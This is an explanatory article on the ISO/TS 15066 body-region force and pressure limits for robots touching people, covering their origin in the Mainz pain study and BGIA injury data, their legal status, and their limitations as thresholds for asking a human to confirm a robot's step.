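# ISO/TS 15066 force and pressure limits as thresholds for robot contact with people

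## What is ISO/TS 15066, and where does it stand now?

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for the safety of industrial robots that work close to people, often with no fence between them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in February 2016 as *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). Its Annex A lists the maximum forces and pressures that a robot may exert on each region of the human body, both in a sustained squeeze and in a brief impact. These limits are based on pain rather than injury. Much of the data came from the University of Mainz, where researchers measured the pain-onset thresholds of 100 adults, meaning the force or pressure at which each person first reported that the sensation of pressure had become painful.

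Since 2025, the main ISO standard for robot installations has also contained force and pressure limits for robot contact with people. ISO has begun work on a replacement for ISO/TS 15066.

### Robots without fences

A conventional industrial arm moves heavy parts quickly along a programmed path and doesn't stop if someone is in the way, so factories kept people out. The engineering organisation EWI explains in *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety* (2018) that guarding was the only way to make a robot safe under the older standards, and that operators had to remove the safeguard to get in, which stopped the machine.

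Many jobs need a person's hands or judgement at some point, and if the robot has to stop every time a person comes near, automating the job may not be worthwhile. ISO gives this as the reason for the specification, noting that people are good at imprecise work and robots bring precision, power and endurance, but a fence keeps the two apart. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) cites operational studies in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to half compared with people working alone.

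The 2016 specification offers four methods for sharing a workspace:

- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot holds still while a person is in the shared space.
- In hand guiding, a person leads the arm directly.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps a protective distance and slows or stops as someone approaches.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, because force and pressure stay below the limits.

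Zanella and colleagues note that only power and force limiting allows for a collision between a moving robot and a person. A lift door works on a similar principle. It sometimes closes on a passenger, which is tolerable because the motor is weak, the edge is soft and the door reverses when it meets resistance. Robot builders can use similar measures. DGUV, the umbrella body of the German statutory accident insurers, divides them into active measures, such as torque sensors and speed limits, and passive ones, such as padding, elastic grippers and rounded shapes.

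When a robot is fenced off, engineers have to show that nobody can reach the moving arm. Once contact became permissible, engineers using power and force limiting had to show instead that the contact would be mild enough, since they accept that the arm will touch someone sooner or later. Annex A gives numerical limits for each body part, because a push that a thigh absorbs easily may hurt a good deal on the temple.

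A robot installation without a fence is still protected. Roberta Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group behind the specification, points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that a "robot cell" is any robot application with safeguards around it. The safeguard can be a fence, a light curtain, a scanner or the robot's own safety functions.

### Squeezes, bumps, force and pressure

The limits come in two sets, because the body tolerates a short knock better than a lasting squeeze.

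ISO defines quasi-static contact as contact in which a moving part of the robot system can clamp part of the operator's body against something else, fixed or moving. A hand caught in a closing car window is an everyday example, because the window keeps pressing on the trapped hand for as long as the motor runs.

Transient contact is a bump in which nothing traps the body part, so it can recoil or pull away. Zanella and colleagues count contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second. The specification sets the transient limits to at least twice the quasi-static limits.

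A single collision can involve both kinds of contact. Zanella and colleagues describe the typical sequence as a brief impact followed by sustained pressing. Which matters more depends largely on what is behind the person. A robot arm that bumps a hand in open air would, at the same speed, squeeze a hand resting against the edge of a table. A designer therefore has to account for nearby objects as well as the robot.

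The limits also come in two units. Force, in newtons, is the total push. Pressure is that push divided by the area that receives it, here in newtons per square centimetre. For an evenly loaded contact area $A$ and pressure $p$, the force is

$$F = A \cdot p.$$

A push of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, wouldn't bother anyone if it came through the pad of a thumb. The pad has an area of about 2 cm², so the pressure is 10 N/cm². Through the point of a drawing pin, with an area of perhaps 0.001 cm², the same force gives 20,000 N/cm² and the pin goes into the skin. A limit on force alone would treat these two contacts as equal. If the only limit were on pressure, a broad padded plate could push very hard on a chest while the pressure at every point stayed low.

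Pressure is rarely even across a real contact area, because an edge on the tool or a bone under the skin concentrates the load. The pressure limit therefore applies to peak pressure, the highest local pressure anywhere in that area. Testers need special equipment to measure it, and a separate ISO document from 2023, ISO/PAS 5672, explains how. Fraunhofer IFF's *Human-Robot Collaboration* describes the German research institute's work on the drafting.

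### From the 2011 standards to the 2025 revision

ISO 10218, the basic safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself and mainly concerns manufacturers. Part 2 covers building that robot into a working installation with a gripper, workpieces and a program, a job usually done by a specialist firm called an integrator. The 2011 editions of both parts already dealt with robots and people working together, but industry wanted far more guidance. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), that demand led the committee to write ISO/TS 15066.

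"TS" stands for technical specification, a document that ranks below a full ISO standard and above a technical report. It records a committee's consensus on a subject that the committee expects to cover in a full standard later. Nelson Shea told a conference in 2016 that such a document is "not quite ready for primetime", according to Control Design. The introduction to ISO/TS 15066 includes a similar caution that ISO expects the values for power and force limiting to evolve in future editions.

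The new editions of ISO 10218 appeared in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 2 absorbed most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The publicly available contents page of the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), lists an Annex M called "Limits for quasi-static and transient contact", the same title as Annex A of the 2016 specification. The title alone doesn't prove that the limits are the same, but Zanella and colleagues report that the committee carried the material over unchanged, and treat the two documents as technically equivalent on the limits.

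Both annexes are informative, so the best-known numbers in collaborative robotics are formally guidance. Requirements appear in the normative parts of a standard.

The 2025 revision also dropped the popular term "collaborative robot" because, as BSI's edition explains, only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. An application means the robot together with its tool, the workpiece, the program and the intended task. According to Control Design, Nelson Shea made the same argument in 2016 with the example of a robot so weak that it could hardly hurt anyone. If that robot handles a knife, the application needs a guard. The standard's introduction contrasts a hot metal bolt, a small payload that can do harm, with a box of paper tissues, a large one that is harmless.

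The wording matters because, according to Zanella and colleagues, a factory that believes a "cobot" is safe by design may skip the other precautions. When a robot changes its tool and task many times a day, no certificate for the arm can establish whether the next task is safe.

### A replacement in preparation

ISO/TS 15066 remains in force alongside the standard that absorbed most of it. ISO confirmed the 2016 edition at a review in 2022 and has classed it as "to be revised" since 26 June 2025. The successor project, ISO/AWI 15066-1, started on 23 June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The series title refers to physical contact with "robots or moving machine parts", and this first part is called "Biomechanical thresholds and data".

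That title extends the subject from robots to moving machine parts in general and separates the thresholds into their own part, so ISO could later revise the numbers separately from the rules for using them. In June 2026, ISO's list of robotics projects had the project at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory phase, with the committee draft, enquiry and approval vote still to come. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a parallel draft technical report on contact limits for machines of every kind, was delayed when it went back to its committee in February 2026. For now, anyone who wants numbers uses those from 2016.

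### What legal force the limits have

ISO standards are voluntary, so a company does not break the law just by ignoring one. Following one does not guarantee that a company is complying with the law either, and BSI prints a warning about this on the British edition. A standard's legal effect comes from the legislation around it, as with the European Union's machinery rules.

The Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, sets out essential health and safety requirements in general terms, such as protecting people from moving parts, and leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. A European standard offers one voluntary way of meeting those requirements. Once the Official Journal of the European Union cites the standard, a manufacturer who complies with its normative clauses gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities initially assume that the machine meets the corresponding requirements.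 Manufacturers may use other technical solutions, but they must then show that the machine meets the requirements without the benefit of that presumption.

The presumption applies only to normative clauses. BSI's edition of ISO 10218-2:2025 links the clause on collaborative applications, which includes power and force limiting, to the Directive. Annex M, which tabulates the contact limits, is only informative. Keeping every contact below these limits is therefore good evidence of care, but whether contacts stay below them does not by itself determine whether the law is met.

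Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive as the legal basis on 20 January 2027, according to a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly paper. Some older texts give 14 January, the date in the Regulation as first published; the consultancy IBF Solutions lists the official correction. Unlike the Directive, the Regulation applies directly in every member state, and Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there is no transition period. It also describes new rules for machines whose behaviour develops through machine learning. These machines must stay within defined limits even as their behaviour changes, and an independent body must certify any machine in which machine learning performs a safety function.

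The European Commission has until August 2028 to write more detailed requirements for AI in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, places these requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead of the EU's AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that standards cannot fill the gap until then, because they cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

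### Who decides which steps need a human's approval

These annexes and clauses depend on someone knowing beforehand what the robot will do. ISO requires the integrator to identify and document the installation's tasks, in consultation with the user, and to work through every reasonably foreseeable combination of task and hazard. This is laborious but possible for an arm that puts the same screw into the same housing all day.

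A general-purpose robot is a robot that carries out many tasks it was not individually programmed for, usually under a learned model, which turns an instruction and camera images into movements. Nobody writes out its task list. Someone asks it to help a man into his coat, and it makes a plan: fetch the coat, lift his forearm, pull the sleeve over the arm, straighten the collar. Each of these is a step, a unit of the plan that a person could approve or refuse. (A home or a hospital lies outside the scope of the ISO documents, but the same robot might do comparable things in a factory.)

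Confirmation is a person's explicit approval of an ordinary step before the robot carries it out. The 2016 specification already requires a different kind of human permission after a fault, when the robot must stop and may resume only after a deliberate restart with the operator outside the shared workspace.

The robot needs a rule for deciding which steps to ask a person about. If it asks about all four steps of the coat plan, and about every step of everything else it does that day, the person answering may soon say yes without looking. If it never asks, it may pull on a shoulder that the man cannot raise. A table of force and pressure limits seems to offer a ready-made way to separate fetching the coat from lifting the forearm. The robot would estimate the force and pressure of the next step and compare them with the limits for the body region involved. The table is public, international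 experts agreed on it, and a computer can apply it.

Even so, the rule could take two forms. The robot might ask for confirmation before any step that would exceed the limit, which treats a person's yes as permission to press harder than the table allows. Or it might refuse those steps and ask about some steps below the limit, in which case the table sets the maximum and something else has to determine when to ask.

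## How much force and pressure is allowed on each part of the body?

ISO sells the full text of ISO/TS 15066, but the limits are available for free. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet for companies that build or use such robots, lists every value in an annex and notes that ISO/TS 15066 adopted them. The table below summarizes the limits for the annex's twelve body regions. A range means the region contains several measured points with different pressure limits.

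| Body region | Quasi-static force (N) | Quasi-static peak pressure (N/cm²) | Transient force (N) | Transient peak pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none | none |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none | none |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 300 | 280–420 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 | 420 | 320–420 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 | 240–340 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 | 280 |
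| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 360 | 420 |
| Upper arms and elbow joints | 150 | 190–220 | 300 | 380–440 |
| Lower arms and wrist joints | 160 | 180–190 | 320 | 360–380 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 | 380–600 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 440 | 440–500 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 | 260 | 420–440 |

The quasi-static force limit is 65 N for the face (about the weight of a 6.6 kg object), 140 N for the hands and fingers (about 14 kg), and 210 N for the back and shoulders (about 21 kg).

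The body regions rank differently by force limit than by pressure limit. The hand has the same force limit as the chest, but the pad of the dominant forefinger has the highest pressure limit on the body, 300 N/cm². The pressure limits are pain-onset thresholds from Mainz, while the force limits come from a review of published work on minor injuries.

### The 29 points

Each body region has one force limit, but the pressure limits are set for 29 points, which testers must be able to find again on different people. For example, the protocol Fraunhofer IFF used for its own later measurements puts the breastbone point 10 cm below the notch at the top of the bone.

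Nine of the points are on the hands. One is the ball of the thumb, and the other eight are four spots listed separately for the dominant and non-dominant hands. The end joint of the forefinger has a limit of 280 N/cm² on the dominant hand and 220 N/cm² on the other. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), the final report on the Mainz measurements, found no clear difference between the two sides and recommends basing the limits on the non-dominant one. This is also practical because a designer rarely knows which hand the robot will touch.

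Some parts of the body have no entry. Muttray and colleagues left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because it is especially sensitive to pain, and the feet because industrial workers wear safety shoes. They measured the pectoral muscle, which has a limit of 170 N/cm², only in men.

Published copies of the table disagree about the forearm. DGUV gives 190 N/cm² for the radial bone and 180 N/cm² for the forearm muscle, whereas Fraunhofer IFF reverses the two values. The original data from Muttray and colleagues support DGUV's version. The third quartile, which three quarters of the measured thresholds do not exceed, was 192 N/cm² for the bone and 181 N/cm² for the muscle. Rounding all the third quartiles in their data to the nearest ten reproduces all 29 of DGUV's pressure limits.

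DGUV's sheet is itself inconsistent about the arm nerve, a point in the crook of the elbow. Its list of body points groups the nerve with the upper arm, where the force limit is 150 N, but its table of limits groups it with the lower arm, where the limit is 160 N. The table above follows the sheet's table of limits.

### Twice as much for a bump

For every part of the body except the head, the transient limits for force and pressure are twice the quasi-static limits. For example, the force limit is 140 N for a hand pinned against a workbench and 280 N for a hand knocked aside in open air.

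The factor of two comes from earlier literature. According to DGUV, the multipliers there were at least two and usually higher, so it considers two sufficiently conservative. Two is a blanket figure, though, and Fraunhofer IFF later measured force factors from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint.

Clamping often starts with an impact, so a single contact may have to meet both sets of limits. DGUV compares the brief initial peak with the transient limit and the force that remains with the quasi-static limit. Suppose a gripper hits a hand resting on a fixture with a peak of 250 N and then keeps pressing at 150 N. The peak is within the 280 N transient limit, but the contact fails because the remaining force exceeds the 140 N quasi-static limit. For a bump in free space, only the maximum force counts, since the person's recoil ends the contact.

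### Keeping the robot away from the head

DGUV's table lists "none" instead of a factor of two for the skull, forehead and face. The sheet gives no reason, but it may be that its layout advice is for designers to generally rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse. Allowing harder knocks would work against that aim.

Muttray and colleagues increased the force by 5 N per second at most points, but by only 2 N per second on the temple because its bone is very thin and has little soft tissue over it. They also used the slower rate on the jaw muscle, where a slipping probe might have injured the ridge that holds the teeth.

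If a layout cannot exclude contact with the head, DGUV asks designers to minimize it and to measure the force and pressure of any that remains. The sheet gives no transient limits for the head, so its only figures for a knock on the forehead are the quasi-static limits of 130 N and 130 N/cm². Contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed.

Designers have to consider what people do near a robot. People lean over the work to watch it, reach in when something jams and bend down for a dropped part, all of which can bring the head into the robot's path. DGUV suggests limiting the arm's range, keeping large movements low when the robot works at a table, and turning edges away from the operator as the arm travels. If a risk remains, designers have to close off the area with a guard, which can be transparent.

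DGUV also advises against clamping any part of the body. If designers can't prevent clamping, it should affect only the arms and hands. A well-designed installation would therefore never clamp someone's back, although the table lists a limit of 210 N for it. For the trunk and legs, the quasi-static limits matter mainly because doubling them gives the limits for a bump.

### Why force and pressure must both pass

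A contact fails if either its force or its peak pressure exceeds the limit. Both limits are needed because the drawing pin described earlier could pass a force limit alone, and the padded plate could pass a pressure limit alone. According to DGUV, the push from a padded surface can overload deeper tissue or knock the person over.

The way the body processes pain is another reason. According to Fraunhofer IFF, signals from pain-sensing nerve endings converge at a point in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum exceeds a threshold. A few strong signals can exceed it, as when an edge digs into the skin, and so can many weak signals from a wide contact area.

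According to DGUV, the decisive case in most installations is a clamped hand or forearm, and pressure is usually the stricter limit because tools and workpieces have edges. If a test fails, the first remedy is normally to reduce the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, the designer has to enlarge the contact surfaces, add padding or fit an elastic gripper.

That remedy depends on the designer knowing what the robot will be holding. A general-purpose robot's contact surface changes when it puts down a cushion and picks up a metal ruler, even if its arm and speed stay the same.

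### The force-area curve

Fraunhofer IFF's report combines the two limits in a curve, which it credits to recommendations that the German accident insurers published in 2009. If $p$ is the pressure limit, $F$ the force limit and $A$ the contact area, the greatest permissible force is

$$F_{\max}(A) = \min(pA,\ F).$$

For small areas, the curve is a straight line rising from zero, because the force that the pressure limit permits is proportional to the area. Once that force reaches the force limit, the curve becomes flat.

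The back of the non-dominant hand has a pressure limit of 190 N/cm² and a force limit of 140 N. The curve bends where the two limits permit the same force:

$$A = \frac{F}{p} = \frac{140\ \text{N}}{190\ \text{N/cm}^2} \approx 0.74\ \text{cm}^2.$$

This is the area of a circle just under a centimetre across. If the load is spread evenly, contact over a smaller area reaches the pressure limit first, and contact over a larger area reaches the force limit first, as the following values show.

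| Contact area (cm²) | Force permitted by the pressure limit (N) | Greatest permissible force (N) | Governing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 19 | pressure |
| 0.5 | 95 | 95 | pressure |
| 0.74 | about 140 | 140 | both |
| 2 | 380 | 140 | force |
| 20 | 3,800 | 140 | force |

For the other points on the body, dividing the force limit by the pressure limit gives the contact area at which both limits are reached together. This area ranges from 0.47 cm², at the pad of the dominant forefinger, to 1.3 cm², at the shoulder joint. Both limits double in a transient contact, so the area stays the same.

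The formula also gives force limits for contact areas where it should not be used. For a needle point of 0.001 cm² on the back of the hand, it permits 0.19 N, but according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp contact shapes on a collaborative robot's surface. Behrens and Elkmann (2021) classed shapes with an effective contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. ISO's draft report on contact limits for machinery gives 0.8 cm² as the minimum contact area for evaluation, slightly more than the area at which the curve for the back of the hand bends.

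### Peak pressure is higher than force divided by area

The worked example assumes that the force is spread evenly over the contact area. The pressure limits in the table are peak values, so they should be compared with the peak pressure, which can be far higher than the average obtained by dividing the total force by the contact area.

In the Mainz tests, pressure was uneven across the probe, which DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes as a square plunger, 14 mm on each side and strongly rounded. Muttray and colleagues, who give its area as about 1.9 cm², covered it with a film of 184 sensor cells, each about 1 mm². On soft tissue, most of the force passed through the probe's rounded corners and edges. Where bone lay close under the skin, the pressure peaked over the bone.

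The median pain-onset threshold at the forefinger pad of the non-dominant hand was 58 N of force and 185 N/cm² of peak pressure. Dividing 58 N by 1.9 cm² gives an average pressure of about 31 N/cm², a sixth of the peak. At the jaw muscle, the medians were 15 N and 66 N/cm², and the average pressure was about an eighth of the peak.

Now suppose a robot clamps the same fingertip with a block shaped like the probe. If the peak pressure grows in proportion to the force, it reaches the pressure limit of 270 N/cm² at about 85 N. Dividing force by area gives an average of only about 74 N/cm² at the force limit of 140 N. Checking that average against the pressure limit would therefore permit a force roughly 1.6 times as high as the limit allows.

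This is a rough estimate, partly because the film did not reach the corners of the probe and the researchers had to extrapolate the pressure there, but it shows why the bend in the curve can't serve as a universal cut-off. Fraunhofer IFF treats the area at the bend as unknown in practice and concludes that an assessor must check both limits for every contact. Checking the pressure limit requires measuring or modelling how the load is distributed, which can't be determined from the total force at the robot's wrist.

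## Where did the numbers come from?

According to DGUV's notes to its table of limits, the values in ISO/TS 15066 come from three sources. Only the 29 quasi-static pressure limits come from the pain study in Mainz. The 12 quasi-static force limits come from a survey of published injury data, and the 36 transient limits rest on a factor taken from two older papers. In its description of the Mainz project, however, DGUV writes that the study delivered the force and pressure limits that went into ISO/TS 15066. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most of the limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature.

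### The Mainz pain study

Doctors have for decades measured pain by pressing probes into people, but when the Mainz institute reviewed the literature in 2010, it found no systematic, standardised measurements across the body. Researchers had used different probes on different body sites, and nearly all reported the force or the average pressure under the probe. DGUV therefore paid for new measurements. According to DGUV, the resulting "pain threshold map" was meant to check, and if necessary adjust, the limits that German accident insurers had published in 2009.

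Muttray and colleagues tested 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66, with a median age of 31.5. Forty worked in metal processing, and the other sixty were students and staff of the university and people they knew. All were healthy. The researchers excluded people with diabetes, clotting disorders, chronic pain or depression, among other conditions, and anyone taking painkillers.

The researchers used an algometer, which presses a probe against the body and records the force. A motor raised the force at a constant rate, which nobody can do reliably by hand, while supports held the body part still. Each participant pressed a button when the pain began, and the probe withdrew. After ten practice runs, the researchers measured all 29 points three times, usually over two days. In *Pressure pain thresholds*, a later journal article on the same experiment, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues add that the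 order was random and that no point was measured twice in a row.

The participants knew the force was coming and could stop it at any moment. They also had time to do so, because at the forefinger pad of the non-dominant hand, the force took about 12 seconds to reach the median threshold. A robot can clamp a finger in a fraction of a second, and the person may be looking elsewhere.

Pain thresholds varied widely. At the jaw muscle, the median peak pressure at pain onset was 66 N/cm², but the 10th percentile was 34 and the 90th was 182, more than five times as high. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the official summary of the project, attributes most of the variation to differences between individuals. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds than women and other participants, while age made little difference.

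### From a sensor film to a peak pressure

The team first tried to measure the pressure under the probe with a loose film, but it creased during the test. Participants felt the creases as sharp points, so their thresholds came out too low. The researchers then had a sensor film made and glued it to the probe.

Even this film did not show the peak pressure directly. Muttray and colleagues calculated it in five steps:

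1. They smoothed the readings by averaging each sensor cell with its neighbours.
2. They corrected the cells on the probe's rounded rim. A tilted cell registers only part of the downward push, so they multiplied its reading by a factor that grows with the tilt.
3. They extended the pressure pattern into the four corners, where the film had no cells.
4. They scaled the whole pattern so that its total force matched the force that the algometer had recorded.
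5. They took the highest value.

The correction factors in step 2 correspond to

$$k = \frac{1}{\cos\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the cell and the flat face of the probe. The factor is 1.04 at 17°, 1.44 at 46° and 3.88 at 75°. For a cell at the outermost edge, most of the reported pressure therefore comes from the correction.

The scaling in step 4 can also overstate peak pressure. If most of the force passed through the corners, the film recorded little of it, and the calculation multiplied a small reading by a large number. In 310 of 8,420 pressure patterns, the film accounted for less than 5% of the force, and the researchers considered the resulting peaks implausible.

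To test repeatability, the researchers measured 40 of the participants again about a week later, half with the same examiner and half with a different one. They expressed agreement as an intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance differences between sessions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Averaged over the body, the correlation for force thresholds was 0.92 with the same examiner and 0.95 with a different one. For peak pressures it was 0.76 and 0.82, which is still good, but it was low at some individual points. With a different examiner, it was 0.24 at the forehead and 0.19 at the thigh muscle.

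Geissler and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the peak pressures at the forehead, breastbone, abdomen and spine. Random error also tends to widen a distribution at both ends, which makes a limit taken from its upper part, as these limits are, somewhat too high.

The case for using peak pressure at all is reasonable but not conclusive. Some participants could point to where it hurt, and the film showed the highest pressure there. Very small probes also cause pain at much lower forces than larger ones. Geissler and colleagues conclude only that peak pressures "could be relevant for pain onset".

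### What the third quartile means

Each pressure limit is the third quartile of the participants' thresholds at that point on the body. If $F(p)$ is the share of people whose threshold is no higher than $p$, the limit $L$ is the pressure at which

$$F(L) = 0.75.$$

A robot pressing exactly at the limit has therefore reached or passed the pain-onset threshold of about three quarters of the group. Only about one quarter would feel no pain, though the limit is easily misread as protecting three quarters.

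The jaw muscle shows what this means in practice. Its limit is 110 N/cm².

| Peak pressure on the jaw muscle (N/cm²) | Share of participants who had reported pain |
|---|---|
| 34 | 10% |
| 47 | 25% |
| 66 | 50% |
| 110 (the limit) | 75% |
| 182 | 90% |

The limit is 1.7 times the median pain threshold. A limit that spared nine out of ten participants pain would have been 34 N/cm², less than a third of the actual one. On the back of the non-dominant hand, it would have been 74 N/cm² instead of 190.

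The onset threshold is the pressure at which a person first notices pain, so pressure above it isn't necessarily agonizing. The experiment didn't measure how much 110 N/cm² hurts someone whose pain starts at 34 N/cm², because the probe withdrew as soon as the person pressed the button.

The three-quarters figure is also for men and women combined. Women's force thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's on average, and their peak pressures were lower at nearly every point. At most points, therefore, probably more than three quarters of women and fewer than three quarters of men would feel pain at the limit.

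Muttray and colleagues did not prescribe a percentile for the limits. They supplied several ranges so that the German standards committee could form its own view of the data. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) records only that specific pressure values "were selected from the data distribution" for the standard. Choosing the third quartile, rather than the median or the 10th percentile, was a judgement about how much discomfort is acceptable in an occasional accident at work, and no measurement could have settled it. Other researchers have since adopted the convention. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, an impact trial with 37 people, also took the 75th percentile as its candidate for a limit.

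A robot that has to decide whether to ask before touching someone therefore can't treat "below the limit" as "painless". Contact just under the pressure limit may still hurt most people.

### The force limits come from injury data

The force limits predate the Mainz study and come from BGIA (now IFA), the accident insurers' research institute. According to DGUV, the institute searched the literature (180 publications) and databases for injuries caused by external mechanical loads, derived a limit for each region of a simple body model, and spot-checked the results in the laboratory. It also drew an analogy with existing limits for closing edges, such as those of powered doors.

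BGIA (2009) published the results as recommendations for companies and revised them in 2011. It described the values as provisional and expected research to change them.

These limits are meant to prevent injury, as measured by the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). Trauma doctors and crash researchers use this scale to rank individual injuries by threat to life, from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). A bruise or a graze is AIS 1.

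The insurers described the target somewhat differently in 2009 and 2017. In 2009, BGIA required that no injury exceed AIS 1. It ruled out deeper bleeding skin wounds, fractures and other skeletal damage, but would have accepted a bruise. DGUV's 2017 sheet places the limits at the onset of injuries below AIS 1, which is stricter and seems to rule out a bruise. Yet the force limits barely changed between the two documents. Nine of the twelve are identical, those for the neck and hand rose by 5 N, and the one for the lower leg fell by 10 N.

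A comparison for half of the body regions shows which source supplied each limit. The Mainz column gives the third quartile of the force thresholds, which the researchers measured together with the pressures.

| Body region | Force limit, 2009 (N) | Force limit now (N) | Mainz force threshold, third quartile (N) | Pressure limit, 2009 (N/cm²) | Pressure limit now (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
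| Face | 65 | 65 | 21 | 20 | 110 |
| Chest | 140 | 140 | 41–49 | 45 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 110 | 36 | 35 | 140 |
| Hands and fingers | 135 | 140 | 56–82 | 60 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220 | 75–81 | 80 | 220–250 |
| Lower legs | 140 | 130 | 64–77 | 45 | 210–220 |

If the committee had taken the force limits from the pain study in the same way as the pressure limits, the limit for the face would be about 21 N instead of 65 N. At 24 of the 29 points, the force limit is higher than every participant's average pain threshold, so with the study's probe, everyone would have reported pain before the force reached the limit.

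This is less alarming than it sounds, because with a contact that small, the robot should reach the pressure limit first and stop. The force limit matters for broad contacts, which the Mainz team did not test, so we can't tell from their data whether a broad push of 140 N on the chest hurts.

The pressure limits changed far more than the force limits and are now between two and nearly six times as high as in 2009. Part of the increase may come from how pressure was measured, since most of the older studies averaged it over the whole probe while the Mainz team looked for the highest local value.

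The change still matters for a contact that spreads its load evenly, where average and peak pressure are equal. For a flat 1 cm² surface pressing on the back of the non-dominant hand, the 2009 pressure limit of 60 N/cm² limited the force to 60 N. Today's pressure limit would permit 190 N, so the force limit of 140 N applies instead. The permissible force has more than doubled, although the force limit itself has hardly changed.

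### The factor of two

DGUV cites two papers for the transient limits. Yamada and colleagues (1997) used a biomechanical method to evaluate pain tolerance for spaces shared by people and robots. Mewes and Mauser (2003) covered how to make crushing points on machines safe by limiting the force.

Neither subject matches how the table uses the factor. Pain tolerance normally means the most pain a person is willing to bear, whereas the Mainz pressures mark the point where pain begins. The table applies one factor to pressures based on pain and to forces based on injury, at every point below the head. This is right only if the ratio between the thresholds for a knock and a squeeze is roughly the same for the onset of pain as for the onset of injury, and the same on a shin as on a belly.

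BGIA's own survey had produced lower ratios. Its recommendations list separate limits for clamping and for impact, and in the regions that the current table covers, the impact limit is only 1.1 to 1.5 times the clamping limit. The switch to a uniform factor of two raised the permissible impact considerably:

| Body region | Impact force limit, 2009 (N) | Transient force limit now (N) |
|---|---|---|
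| Chest | 210 | 280 |
| Hands and fingers | 180 | 280 |
| Back and shoulders | 250 | 420 |
| Thighs and knees | 250 | 440 |

BGIA allowed impacts of up to 175 N on the skull and 90 N on the face, but the current table has no transient limits for either.

DGUV did not present the factor of two as final. The 2017 sheet announced further research on impacts, and DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* refers to "estimated factors" that experiments with Fraunhofer IFF have since made it possible to check.

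### Why pain and not injury?

The limits are based on pain rather than injury, and *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for this choice. First, nobody has accurate data on the threshold for mild injury, partly because experiments to find it would be unethical. Second, pain begins before mild injury does, so a contact that stays below the pain threshold should cause no injury.

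A researcher can ethically ask a volunteer to press a button when contact starts to hurt, but can't continue until a blood vessel bursts. Injury can still serve as a criterion, and the force limits use it. The committee built the table from careful measurements of pain and a patchy literature on injury.

There is decent evidence that pain comes before injury. Park and colleagues pressed 15 points on 90 Korean men until they reported pain, and a dermatologist who examined 4,050 photographs of their skin found dents, reddening and four scratches, but no severe damage. Nobody reported a mark that lasted until the next day. People also accept much more force than it takes to cause the first pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports a trial with 40 men in which the average force, depending on the body part, was 24 to 107 N at pain onset and 90 to 430 N at the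 maximum bearable level.

In 12,047 measurements at Mainz, Muttray and colleagues recorded 211 skin changes in 61 of 101 people. (The 101 include a woman whom they withdrew from the study because she bruised.) Most of the changes were reddening that faded within minutes. Twelve were small grazes, and 16 were bruises (haematomas) on the pelvis, thigh or calf of ten people, eight of them women. All of them healed completely.

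Bruises were rare, at one per 750 measurements, and none appeared after only one press on a spot. But DGUV's definition of the onset of injury includes a minor haematoma, so for the people who bruised, injury began at loads they had chosen as the onset of pain. In all 16 cases, the recorded forces were below today's force limit for that body region. In ten, every recorded peak pressure was also below today's pressure limit, though the peak values for the thigh are among the least reliable in the study. Contact within the limits can therefore leave a bruise if it is repeated in the same place.

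According to *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), how well pain indicates injury depends on the contact area, the part of the body, and whether the pain arises near the skin or deeper down, but the Mainz team used only one size and shape of probe.

Muttray and colleagues pressed each participant only up to his or her own pain threshold, and concluded that pain-onset thresholds are a safe limit for clamping and squeezing healthy people. A larger problem is that the table sets the same limit for everyone, at the third quartile. A participant whose jaw muscle began to hurt at 34 N/cm² was never exposed to anything close to the limit of 110 N/cm², so the skin examinations provide no evidence of what that pressure would do to such a person. They support the limit only for people whose threshold is at or above it, about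 a quarter of the group.

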